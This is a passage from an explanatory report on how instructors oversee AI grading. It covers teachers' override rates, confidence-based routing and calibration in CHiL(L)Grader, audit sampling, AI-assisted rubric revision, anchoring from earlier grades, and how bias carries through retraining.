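With staged explanations, teachers were 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong AI mark as a right one. A ratio of 1 would mean they were equally likely to change either.

The ratio also helps in judging how much to trust an override. Multiplying it by the odds that an AI mark is wrong gives the odds that a mark the teacher changed was wrong. If 10% of the AI's marks are wrong, the starting odds are 1 to 9. With staged explanations, a teacher's change raises the odds to 11.5 to 9, or a 56% chance that the AI was wrong. With summaries, it raises them to 4.6 to 9, or 34%, so about two out of three overrides would replace a correct mark.

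A teacher can have a high ratio and still miss most errors. One who changed a single obviously wrong mark and accepted everything else would have an infinite ratio. Take the earlier example of 200 scripts with 20 wrong scores, and assume that every change to a wrong score corrects it. At the high-confidence rates in the table, review with staged explanations would leave about 18 errors, and review with summaries would leave about 31, which is more than the 20 left with no review.

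The sample is too small to support much of this. The published breakdown lists 16 questions, four of which had a wrong AI mark. If both blocks followed this breakdown, the 14 teachers saw at most 56 wrong marks with each kind of explanation, and fewer if some chose to mark those answers themselves. Even if they opened every AI mark and all their decisions were independent, the 95% ranges would be roughly 6 to 22 for staged explanations and 3 to 7 for summaries. The real uncertainty is greater because the same teachers and questions recur. Only one right mark in the breakdown was labelled low confidence, so the 36% in the table may describe reactions to a single question.

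The study suggests that presenting reasons in stages reduces needless changes, but it doesn't show by how much or whether the same would be true for essays. All the teachers were employees of Geniebook, the education company that funded the research and employs two of its three authors.

Another design shows only part of the AI's reasoning, so the reviewer has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar, and found that it reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites a result in which partial solutions did better than no explanation but worse than complete ones.

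### Requiring a reason for acceptance as well as for an override

An instructor who is unsure about a score has an incentive to accept it if accepting takes one click and overriding requires a written reason. The software could require a sentence in both cases, such as one identifying the passage that best supports the score. If each sentence took 15 seconds, this would add 50 minutes to a batch of 200 essays.

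No published experiment on grading appears to have tested requiring instructors to give a reason each time they accept an AI grade. The requirement could easily become a formality, with instructors pasting "meets the criteria" 200 times. Doctors already suffer from alert fatigue, which *Who Does What* mentions as a risk of forcing designs. Asking for a reason on a random tenth of acceptances would take only about five minutes, but instructors could still accept the other grades as easily as before.

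Uma and colleagues propose adding extra steps only when a teacher changes the AI's mark. Their software would ask for a brief reason, and might add an "are you sure?" prompt when the AI's confidence is high. This makes sense if needless changes are the main danger, which may be the case when the AI marks more accurately than the teachers. But teachers who saw staged explanations already left 43% of the wrong high-confidence marks unchanged, and the prompt could raise that share.

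### Seeding scripts with known marks

Seeding measures whether reviewers are paying attention. Exam boards that mark on screen use it with human markers. Senior examiners agree on marks for some scripts in advance, and the software mixes those scripts into each marker's queue. If a marker's scores stray too far from the agreed marks, the board can stop them from marking until someone has investigated.

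To test the review of AI scores, a department would also have to control the suggested score on each seeded script. It should give some scripts a wrong score, to measure how often reviewers catch an error, and others a right one, to measure how often they change a score needlessly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses this structure to study AI-assisted writing. Its 214 participants reviewed five AI-generated plans and drafts, three with one plausible planted error each and two with none.

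Reviewers' vigilance is hard to measure with an audit sample when errors are rare. If the AI gets four scores wrong in a batch of 200, regrading 20 scripts will probably turn up one of them or none. A department can plant as many wrong scores as it needs, but it still needs a lot of them for a reliable result. If an instructor catches six out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Pooling results across the department would narrow the range to between 50% and 70% if reviewers caught 60 out of 100. At five minutes per script, those 100 readings take more than eight hours.

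The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Reviewers who catch an absurd zero may still miss a middling score that the AI has given to a strong essay. Planting essays from past years avoids putting a wrong score on a current student's work, but an instructor with a class of 30 may notice an unfamiliar essay, so seeding suits large courses and public exams better than a single class.

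The same material can be used for training. Uma and colleagues suggest exercises in which teachers find and correct the AI's grading errors, much as pilots practise for autopilot failures. Unlike a hidden seed, an announced exercise can't show how closely a teacher checks scores during routine grading.

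## Choosing which answers the instructor reviews

To route the right answers to the instructor, software has to predict which of the AI's scores are wrong before anyone has checked them.

### How CHiL(L)Grader sorts the answers

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading short answers that makes this prediction from the AI's confidence. Its AI is Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that the researchers first trained on thousands of graded answers. The system handles a new exam in five steps.

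1. For each answer, the software goes through every grade the question allows, such as 0 to 5, and computes the probability that the model would output it. The logarithm of that probability is the grade's raw score, *z*.
2. It rescales the raw scores with a number called the temperature, *T*. The grade with the highest rescaled probability is the suggested score, and that probability is the AI's confidence.
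3. It compares the confidence with a threshold.
4. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the AI's score becomes the final grade. If not, a teacher grades the answer.
5. After the exam, the software retrains the model on the teacher's grades, mixed with older examples, and recalculates the temperature.

The rescaled probability of grade *g* is

*P*(*g*) = exp(*z*<sub>*g*</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>*h*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*h*</sub> / *T*),

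where the sum runs over all the possible grades *h*. Suppose the model gives a 4 a probability of 80%, a 3 15% and a 5 5%. A temperature of 2 flattens these to 59%, 26% and 15%. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 96%, 3% and less than 1%. The 4 stays on top either way, so the temperature changes the AI's confidence but never its score.

To choose the temperature, Raikote and colleagues used answers with known grades. They tried values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its scores that are right:

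ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *n*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in the bin and *n* is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and the researchers treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable.

ECE can be acceptable even when the software is overconfident in the scores it would release. Suppose it grades 100 answers. Its scores for 60 of them have an average confidence of 95%, but only 48 (80%) are right. Its scores for the other 40 have an average confidence of 65%, and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, which passes. But the software would release the 60 high-confidence scores, and 20% of those are wrong, four times the 5% their confidence implies.

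Rescaling also does little to change which answers have the lowest confidence. On a question with only two possible grades, it can't change how the answers rank by confidence at all. It is mainly useful for setting the threshold, because it makes a grade with 90% confidence right about 90% of the time.

### Results on three sets of answers

Raikote and colleagues tested the system on answers from primary-school science, university engineering courses and a master's course in data mining. For each set of answers, the table shows the round in which the accepted scores agreed best with human grades.

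| Answers | Possible grades | ECE before and after rescaling | Coverage | QWK, accepted | QWK, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 0 to 5, 8 or 10 | 0.270, 0.094 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Primary science | 0 to 4 | 0.089, 0.084 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| Engineering | 0 to 2 | 0.097, 0.046 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

In the researchers' detailed results, only two of the three sets reached expert level, meaning a QWK of at least 0.80, and the highest coverage at which either did so was 44.6%. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' summary, which reports automatic scoring of 35–65% of answers at expert level. That range was also the coverage they aimed for when they set the threshold. In primary science, the QWK of accepted scores fell from 0.764 to 0.410 in the next round, then recovered to 0.715.

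The researchers cite the gap of 0.347 between the two data mining values, 0.882 and 0.535, as proof that routing works. These values come from 131 answers, of which the software accepted 46 and rejected 85. The average error was 0.70 points on accepted answers and 2.17 on rejected ones, so the confidence score did separate better grades from worse ones.

But the accepted grades were less exact than "expert level" suggests. The published breakdown implies that 21 of the 46 matched the human grade, 20 were one point off, and the other five were off by an average of 2.4 points. The threshold for this set was only 0.4, so the software could accept a score with an estimated 60% chance of being wrong. A one-point error may be tolerable on a ten-point question, but it is a fifth of the marks on a five-point question.

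### Retraining and the missing labels

Raikote and colleagues report that one round of corrections raised the QWK of accepted data-mining answers from 0.458 to 0.882. The model had only three corrections to learn from, because it had accepted 97.7% of the first 130 answers. Those corrections came from a set of existing grades rather than a live teacher.

Across the whole next batch, including rejected answers, the improvement was much smaller. QWK rose from 0.705 to 0.719 on questions the model had trained on and from 0.365 to 0.474 on new ones. Exact matches fell from 41.6% to 30.3% on the questions used in training. Coverage also dropped to 35.1%, so much of the gain among accepted answers probably came from accepting fewer answers.

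Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns from new examples. To prevent this, the software adds graded answers from the three earlier questions most similar to each question in the corrections. When the researchers retrained a different model without these older examples, its QWK fell from 0.863 on one batch to 0.025 on the next.

Recalculating the temperature after each exam creates a bigger difficulty. CHiL(L)Grader does so using the answers whose scores it accepted, but the ECE compares confidence with accuracy, which can't be measured without human grades. Although every answer in the experiments already had a human grade, no teacher has graded the accepted answers in live use.

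If the software treated its own accepted scores as correct, accuracy would be 100% by definition, and the best temperature would be whichever one pushed confidence closest to 100%. More answers would then pass the threshold in the next exam, with no evidence that the scores had improved. Teachers' corrections are real labels, but they cover only the low-confidence answers, so they can't show how often confident scores are right. Last year's exam could supply labels if the questions and rubric have barely changed. Otherwise, a teacher has to grade a random sample of the accepted answers.

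### What a higher threshold buys

Raising the threshold makes the released scores more accurate and gives the instructor more to read. In the last round on engineering answers, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the QWK of accepted scores from 0.672 to 0.840 but cut coverage from 90.3% to 44.6%.

Here is the same trade-off for an invented batch of 300 answers, in which the AI gets 50 scores wrong. The instructor takes two minutes per answer and makes no mistakes.

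| Threshold | Scores released | Wrong scores released | Answers the instructor reads | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 180 | 6 hours |
| 0.80 | 210 | 15 | 90 | 3 hours |
| 0.60 | 270 | 33 | 30 | 1 hour |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 saves three hours and releases 11 more wrong scores. Lowering it again to 0.60 saves another two hours and releases another 18. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong score does. Under the assumptions made earlier for the history essay, software should release a score only when it is about 98% likely to be right, which is far above the 0.4 threshold used for data mining. An instructor could also set a higher threshold for students close to the pass mark, for whom one point matters more.

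Four errors remain even at 0.95, because confidence measures how strongly the model favours one grade over the others, and the grade it favours can be wrong. An AI that deducts a point for every skipped step, in a course that allows students to skip steps, may do so with high confidence on every script. Routing won't send those scripts to the instructor, and retraining won't fix the problem because the model learns only from answers the instructor corrected.

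### Agreement between repeated runs

CHiL(L)Grader needs the model's internal probabilities, which an instructor using an ordinary chatbot can't see. A simpler signal is whether the AI gives the same score when it grades an answer several times. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) had GPT-4o grade each physics exam answer five times. The rubric had three items, each worth 0 or 1, and the most common result became the score.

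They measured the variation between runs with normalised entropy,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / log₂ 5,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the five runs that gave result *i*. It is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. If four runs agree and one differs, *H* is 0.31. If the runs split three to two, it is 0.42. A threshold of 0.4 therefore ignores a single dissenting run.

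Two people also graded every answer, and Chen and Wan counted an AI score as a likely error if it differed from both human scores. The table shows how many of these likely errors a reviewer would find on two of the questions. For the numerical question, it uses the rubric Chen and Wan revised after studying the AI's mistakes.

| Question | Answers sent for review | Share of answers reviewed | Share of likely errors found |
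|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Any disagreement | 27.1% | 69.2% |
| Conceptual | *H* above 0.4 | 17.7% | 46.2% |
| Numerical | Any disagreement | 21.7% | 57.1% |
| Numerical | *H* above 0.4 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Reviewing a random 17.7% of answers would find about 17.7% of the errors, so disagreement between runs is a much better guide than chance. But it missed seven of the 20 likely errors on these two questions, because the five runs on each of those answers were identical.

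Newer models may vary too little between repeated gradings for disagreement to be a useful signal. Claude and Gemini almost always repeated their marks in OpRaise's rescoring test, so a rule based on disagreement would have flagged almost no answers. The handwritten mathematics tests found no reliable cut-off for GPT-5.1.

### What an audit sample adds

Since both signals miss confident errors, an instructor needs a blind audit sample of the released answers to estimate how many there are.

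An instructor who checks 60 random answers and finds no grading errors can be fairly confident only that the true error rate is below about 5%. If a share *p* of all released scores is wrong, the chance that all 60 answers were scored correctly is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. Lowering the limit on the error rate to 1% would take about 300 answers with no grading errors. If the instructor finds three errors in 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

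These figures assume a large pool of released answers. In the invented batch, 210 answers are released at a threshold of 0.80. If a sample of 60 contained no errors, the other 150 could still contain about eight.

An audit is better at detecting a constant shift in the AI's scores. Suppose the gap between the AI's and the instructor's scores has a standard deviation of one point. The average gap over 60 answers has a standard error of 0.13 points, so the audit would clearly reveal an AI that is half a point too harsh.

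The instructor also has to decide what counts as an error. The two people who graded each of Chen and Wan's physics questions gave identical marks on all three rubric items only 70% to 74% of the time. If every difference counted as an error, even an excellent AI would have a high error rate in an audit, so it is better to count only differences larger than the usual gap between two human graders.

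### Whether to show the AI's score on routed answers

When the software sends a doubtful answer to the instructor, it can show or hide the AI's score. Two experiments outside education suggest that showing the score adds little and may do harm.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that there was no disease and less accurate when it was uncertain.

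The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers then calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. For one common lung finding, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, a radiologist should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate.

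*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested such a division of work. About 2,000 online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with GPT-4o as the AI. The time in the table is an average over all statements, counting those the AI decided alone as zero.

| Who decides | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not see the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48.3 |
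| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 |

Results were best when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. But when a person had to decide every statement, seeing the estimate improved accuracy by about 3.5 points. A university that allows routing can therefore hide the AI's score on routed answers with little loss of accuracy. One that requires a human decision on every grade has more reason to show the score, despite the risk of automation bias.

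Both experiments used yes-or-no judgements, whereas an essay can receive many marks. The fact-checking AI was also unusually well calibrated, because the researchers had about 42,000 statements with known answers. The case for having people do some of the judging also weakens as models improve. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

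### Time saved on a batch of 300

Coverage of 70% does not mean the instructor saves 70% of the grading time. The table gives an invented budget, in minutes, for the batch of 300 answers. It assumes checking a suggested score takes 1.5 minutes instead of two, and routed answers take 2.5 minutes because they are harder than average.

| Task | Grade everything by hand | Review every AI score | Route at 0.80 and audit |
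|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up and testing the AI | – | 60 | 60 |
| Grading or reviewing | 600 | 450 | 225 |
| Auditing 60 released answers | – | – | 120 |
| Total | 600 | 510 | 405 |

Routing saves about a third of the time here, or 43% if the instructor can reuse the set-up. The audit takes up much of the potential saving, but it would also correct about four of the 15 wrong scores that the threshold lets through.

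The budget leaves out the graded answers needed to set the temperature and the threshold. Raikote and colleagues used 260 to 540 for each set, on top of at least 3,650 for training. At two minutes each, grading 260 answers takes nearly nine hours, almost as long as grading the whole batch by hand. This kind of routing makes sense for a course that repeats its questions and has kept its old grades, but not for one lecturer with a new exam.

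Published savings are often larger because they count fewer tasks. *A RAG-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Abbi, Skouri and Raoufi, 2026) compared an instructor's grading of 56 engineering laboratory reports with grading by GPT-4o, which also received the rubric, model solutions and course materials. The instructor took 392 minutes and GPT-4o took 84, a saving of 79%. The 84 minutes covered evaluating the reports and producing scores and feedback, but not setting up the system. They also excluded instructor review, which the researchers deliberately left out of the test, so the 79% doesn't show how much time an instructor would save while still overseeing the grading. If the instructor had then spent three minutes checking each report, the total would have been 252 minutes and the saving 36%.

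The same test shows why it matters which check an instructor chooses. The AI's grades averaged 3.55 points out of 100 below the instructor's, and the average size of the error was also 3.55. The two figures can match only if the AI almost never graded higher than the instructor. Adding 3.55 points to every grade would have cut the typical error to about 1.3 points. The instructor could have found this shift with a small audit instead of reviewing all 56 reports.

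The fact-checking experiment measured the saving better because it timed people doing their part of the work. Showing them the AI's estimate on every statement saved 8% of their time. Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high saved 59% to 67%, again not counting set-up. So most of the saving in routing comes from the answers that nobody reads, where errors are also hardest to find.

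### How a teacher found scoring errors in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts's state tests, the MCAS, a computer gives the first score on essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people score 10% of them as a check, according to the state education department's web page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (DESE, 2025). In grade 10, both a computer and a person score every essay. If the computer can't score an essay, it goes to a person.

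In 2025, a temporary technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays, or 0.2% (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The department said the fault affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the corrections left students' overall results unchanged.

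A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were checking their preliminary results. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* describes three essays whose scores looked wrong to the teacher. Two were off by one and two points, and the third received zero out of seven, but the teacher thought it deserved a six. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated, rescored the affected essays, re-examined random batches, and had resolved the problem by early August.

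Sending unscorable essays to a person would not catch a fault like this one, because a zero counts as a score. A random 10% check should have included about 140 of the affected essays, if most of them came from grades 3 to 8. But those 140 would have been scattered among some 75,000 checks and would hardly have changed the average agreement between computer and human scorers. To catch such a fault, a testing agency needs an alert for each large gap between the two scores, such as a zero from the computer and a six from a person.

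A teacher caught the fault during the state's review period by reading the essays and noticing that one score was absurd. A teacher who had seen only essays with scores that were off by one or two points might have attributed the difference to ordinary disagreement between graders.

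## Repeated rounds of correction to the rubric and the model

An instructor who finds a wrong AI score can correct only that score, or can also change the grading set-up so that the AI does not repeat the mistake. This usually takes several rounds. In each round, the AI grades a sample of scripts, the instructor inspects the scores they disagree with and changes the rubric, the examples or the model, and the AI grades again.

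Suppose the AI grades 20 of the history essays and scores six lower for use of evidence than the instructor does. In four of the six, the student weighs two sources against each other without naming the historians, and the AI gives no credit for it. The instructor adds a sentence to the rubric saying that such comparisons count. The AI regrades the 20 essays, and the instructor checks that those four scores have risen and the others haven't changed. Grading another 20 essays would show whether the new sentence causes problems in other essays.

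Human graders work in a similar way without AI. Sapkota and Murshed describe them practising on sample answers, revising the rubric when unexpected answers appear, and comparing borderline cases. An LLM that grades each answer separately does none of this unless someone builds these steps into the process.

Rounds of correction can also change the instructor's standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who graded AI-written text to build an automatic checker. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of fault and relaxed others that proved too strict, a change the paper calls criteria drift. This may mean people discover what they value by grading, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether they are partly reacting to the outputs in front of them. An instructor could likewise end up with a rubric that suits the first 20 essays better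 than the other 180.

### Changing the wording, the examples or the model

| What changes | What the instructor can inspect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric's wording | Every sentence | Restore the old text |
| Graded examples in the prompt | The examples, but not what the AI infers from them | Remove or replace them |
| The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Only the scores that result | Return to a saved copy of the old model |

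CHiL(L)Grader changes the model's weights by retraining it on teachers' grades. Raikote and colleagues do this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is easier to remove than a change to the whole model. An instructor who uses a commercial chatbot can't change its weights or stop the company from changing them.

A rubric change that is easy to read can still have surprising effects. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four instructors and GPT-4o score handwritten answers to a physics problem. Their first rubric gave one overall mark for each of six skills. They then rewrote it as a checklist with points for specific steps, and scored ten new answers.

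Agreement among the four instructors, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.88 in the first round to 0.94 in the second. On middling answers, it rose from 0.28 to 0.89. With GPT-4o included as a fifth rater, agreement on middling answers rose from 0.30 to between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the model's randomness setting. The checklist may have caused the improvement, but the two rounds used different answers, and the first round included only three middling ones.

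Tang and colleagues also tried adding a full-mark answer to the prompt as an example, along with the instructors' scores for it. On middling answers, the correlation including GPT-4o fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The instructors gave one answer an average of 14.5 out of 20, while GPT-4o's average was between 9 and 13 without the example and between 3 and 6 with it. An instructor could not have predicted this from the example alone.

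A single perfect answer may have done harm because it doesn't show the AI how to award partial credit. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) had better results with a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay. Choosing examples that resembled the essay being graded did not help.

### How GradeHITL questions an expert

In the history example, the instructor had to work out why the AI's scores were wrong. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GradeHITL, in which the AI instead generates questions about the rubric.

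1. GPT-4o grades answers that experts have already marked, and gives its reasoning.
2. An LLM writes questions about the rubric and the marked answers. For the history essay, it might ask whether citing two historians who disagree counts as weighing them.
3. The software ranks the questions, putting first those that concern grades the AI was unsure of. An expert answers the top questions, and an LLM answers the rest.
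4. The software adds each question and its answer to the prompt and keeps the pair only if the AI then grades correctly.
5. For a batch of wrongly graded answers, a selector picks two of the stored pairs. One LLM uses them to diagnose the errors and suggest improvements, and another turns the suggestions into new rules for the rubric.
6. The software tests several candidate rubrics and carries the best ones forward.

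The selector learns by trial and error, gaining a point when the rewritten rubric leads to the right grade on an answer the AI had got wrong and losing a point when it doesn't. The rewriting adds, edits or deletes only the extra rules, so the experts' scoring guide stays intact. An instructor could read the new rules and strike out any that seemed wrong.

Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on 1,376 answers that mathematics teachers had given to six questions about teaching. Experts had graded them on a three-point scale. The system used 80% of the answers to improve the rubric and the rest, about 46 per question, to test it. The table averages the results over the six questions.

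| Method, all with GPT-4o | Grades that match the experts' | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 62.2% | 0.56 |
| Automatic rewriting, without questions | 79.5% | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL, pairs picked at random | 79.5% | 0.72 |
| GradeHITL, pairs picked by the trained selector | 82.0% | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from automatically rewriting the rubric to fit the marked answers. Adding questions and answers picked at random did not improve accuracy, but adding those picked by the trained selector raised it by 2.5 percentage points, or about one more correct grade per question in the test. Because an LLM answered some of the questions, the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from the expert.

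The method also needs about 180 answers per question to be marked in advance. In a single class, an instructor who marked that many would leave little for the AI to grade.

### Rubrics that an AI writes

In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), an LLM rewrote the whole rubric without the expert's questions. In each of ten rounds, the LLM scored ten essays, compared its scores and reasons with the human scores, and drafted a new rubric. The software kept the draft only if it raised QWK on 100 other essays.

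On one public collection of essays, a rubric that began as a single sentence stating the scale reached a QWK of 0.48 after revision, compared with 0.26 for the unrevised, human-written official rubric. Gains were less reliable on essays from the TOEFL English test, where only two of the five models improved. Revising the official TOEFL rubric lowered its QWK from 0.58 to 0.56.

The revised rubrics contained explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". These rules are easy to read, but a rule can predict past marks without being a good reason for them. If strong essays in the sample happened to be long, a rule that rewards length would raise agreement with past marks and encourage students to pad their work.

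Teachers who tried AI-written rubrics liked them mainly as first drafts. In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026), 25 US schoolteachers attended workshops where they used MagicSchool.ai to write rubrics for a programming task. On a five-point scale, they rated the rubrics 4.1 on average for how clearly they separated levels of performance, but rated the ease of adding, removing or revising criteria only 2.75. Some wanted to change how many points a criterion carried without regenerating the whole rubric.

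Several teachers also thought the AI scored more harshly than they would. In one case, it treated an optional feature of the task as a main criterion. Riahi and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure whether the rubrics made grading more accurate.

### Benchmark reports in CoGrader

CoGrader relies more on examples, because qualities such as creativity in a project report are hard to define in advance. Instructors can choose from criteria that the AI (again GPT-4o) suggests or describe new ones in their own words, which the AI checks for overlap with the rest. They mark each criterion as "auto grade" if they are willing to rely on the AI's result, or as "score reference" if they want its score only as a starting point.

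The instructor picks a strong report and a weak one as benchmarks and corrects their scores and comments. The AI then regrades the other reports against these benchmarks. The instructor can change or discard the new scores, or pick new benchmarks and repeat the process. Correcting two reports can therefore change the scores of a whole class, which saves time if the corrections are sound but spreads any errors in them to other reports.

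Chen and colleagues tested CoGrader with four academics and eight PhD students who had experience teaching a master's course in data visualisation. Each graded five reports from the course. They changed an average of 64% of the AI's scores and comments on the "score reference" criteria. For reliability, they rated the AI's first scores 4.9 out of 7 and the scores after comparison with the benchmarks 6.1.

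The participants ranked the reports much as the original graders had, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 25 of their 60 letter grades matched the originals, and one report that had earned a B− received grades ranging from A− to C. Part of the mismatch arose because the course had curved its letter grades, while the participants used a fixed scale.

The study can't show that the benchmarks made grading more consistent, since nobody graded the reports without CoGrader for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the changes to the AI's scores were improvements. An instructor can keep five reports in mind at once, so the benchmarks might matter more, or work less well, in a class of 200.

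### Earlier grades in the prompt

When CoGrader regrades a report, its prompt includes the AI's current scores and comments, which could anchor the new ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that seven of eight models marked the same work lower when the prompt included a random low score from an earlier attempt. On a scale from 0 to 5, the mark fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect in the one case tested.

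After changing the rubric, an instructor wants a new judgement under the new wording. The simplest way to get one is to leave out CoGrader's earlier score, although that score may contain useful information because it is not random.

Grades for other students can also influence the AI, which may be why GPT-5.1 Instant marked the UK bioscience essays so generously in a single chat. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using 50 reports from a graduate software-engineering course. Grok-4.1-Fast graded each report without any history, and then with all its earlier grading in the prompt, once in alphabetical order by file name and once in reverse.

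Including the history changed the grades significantly. Reversing the order did not significantly change their overall level, but it changed the ranking, so a student's place in the class could depend on their file name. The intraclass correlation between the two orders was 0.53, compared with at least 0.67 between repeated gradings without history.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the history moved the AI away from human standards, but their evidence is thin. The percentages they report imply that teaching assistants gave about 12 of the 50 reports a B or lower. The AI placed five of those in its bottom fifth when it graded without the history, and four or three when it graded with the history.

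Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier verdicts also affected yes-or-no judgements of computer code, forum comments and meals. Across 12 models, a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts shifted the probability of the next verdict by about five percentage points. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but the paper's formula and negative average imply a shift away from them. The recommended remedy in either case is a fresh session for every item.

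A correction to one grade is more likely to affect later grades when an instructor pastes essays into one long chat. If the instructor disputes the score for essay 12 and then pastes in essay 13, the dispute becomes part of the instructions for every later essay but does not appear in any rubric. Grading software can easily avoid this by sending each essay separately.

### How bias passes from one round to the next

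When a new model learns from reviewed scores, it also learns whatever errors the reviewers left in them. Suppose an AI marks every answer one point too harshly, reviewers remove a share *c* of the error, and the next model learns the corrected marks exactly. After *n* rounds, the remaining bias in points is

bias = (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If reviewers correct half the remaining error in each round, a one-point bias falls to 0.5 and then 0.25. If they correct a tenth, it falls to 0.9 and then 0.81, and takes seven rounds to drop below half a point, which is seven years for an exam that runs once a year.

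This assumes that reviewers see every answer. If they see only 30% of the answers and correct half the error on those, the other 70% enter the training data with the AI's scores. The average error in the training data is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 points. If the next model learns the same level of harshness for all answers, it will be 0.85 points too harsh, and the model after that will be 0.72 points too harsh.

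The bias may not shrink at all on the kinds of answer that nobody reviews, such as answers that skip steps and that the AI marks harshly but with high confidence. The table shows the AI's bias in points in each case.

| Model | Half the error corrected | A tenth corrected | Half corrected on 30% of answers | Kinds of answer that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 |
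| Third | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1 |

Leaving unreviewed scores out of the training data stops the AI from learning its own errors but gives it no corrections to learn from. Reviewers may also neglect answers they could check. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of image labelling, warns that people tend to stop inspecting items the software has not flagged.

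Retraining can make a model more accurate and more biased at the same time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports this result in experiments with classifiers retrained on a mix of new human labels and labels they had produced themselves.

Models can also exaggerate a bias in the data they learn from. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Their judgements were slightly biased, and an AI trained on them was more biased still. New participants became more biased after seeing the AI's answers, but not after seeing only other people's answers.

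If each new model magnifies the bias in its training marks by a factor *a*, and reviewers correct a fraction *c* of the bias, every round multiplies the bias by *a*(1 − *c*). When reviewers correct half the bias, it shrinks if *a* is below 2. When they correct only a tenth, it grows if *a* is above about 1.11.

How much reviewers correct depends partly on how much work each correction takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online participants check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Retraining needs the right score, which a flag alone does not provide, but requiring reviewers to enter it may reduce the number of corrections they make.

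In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Distrust did not have that effect among the Greek teachers, perhaps because nearly all of them were wary of AI grading or because marking leaves more room for judgement than copying a figure from a table.

### When the rubric changes midway

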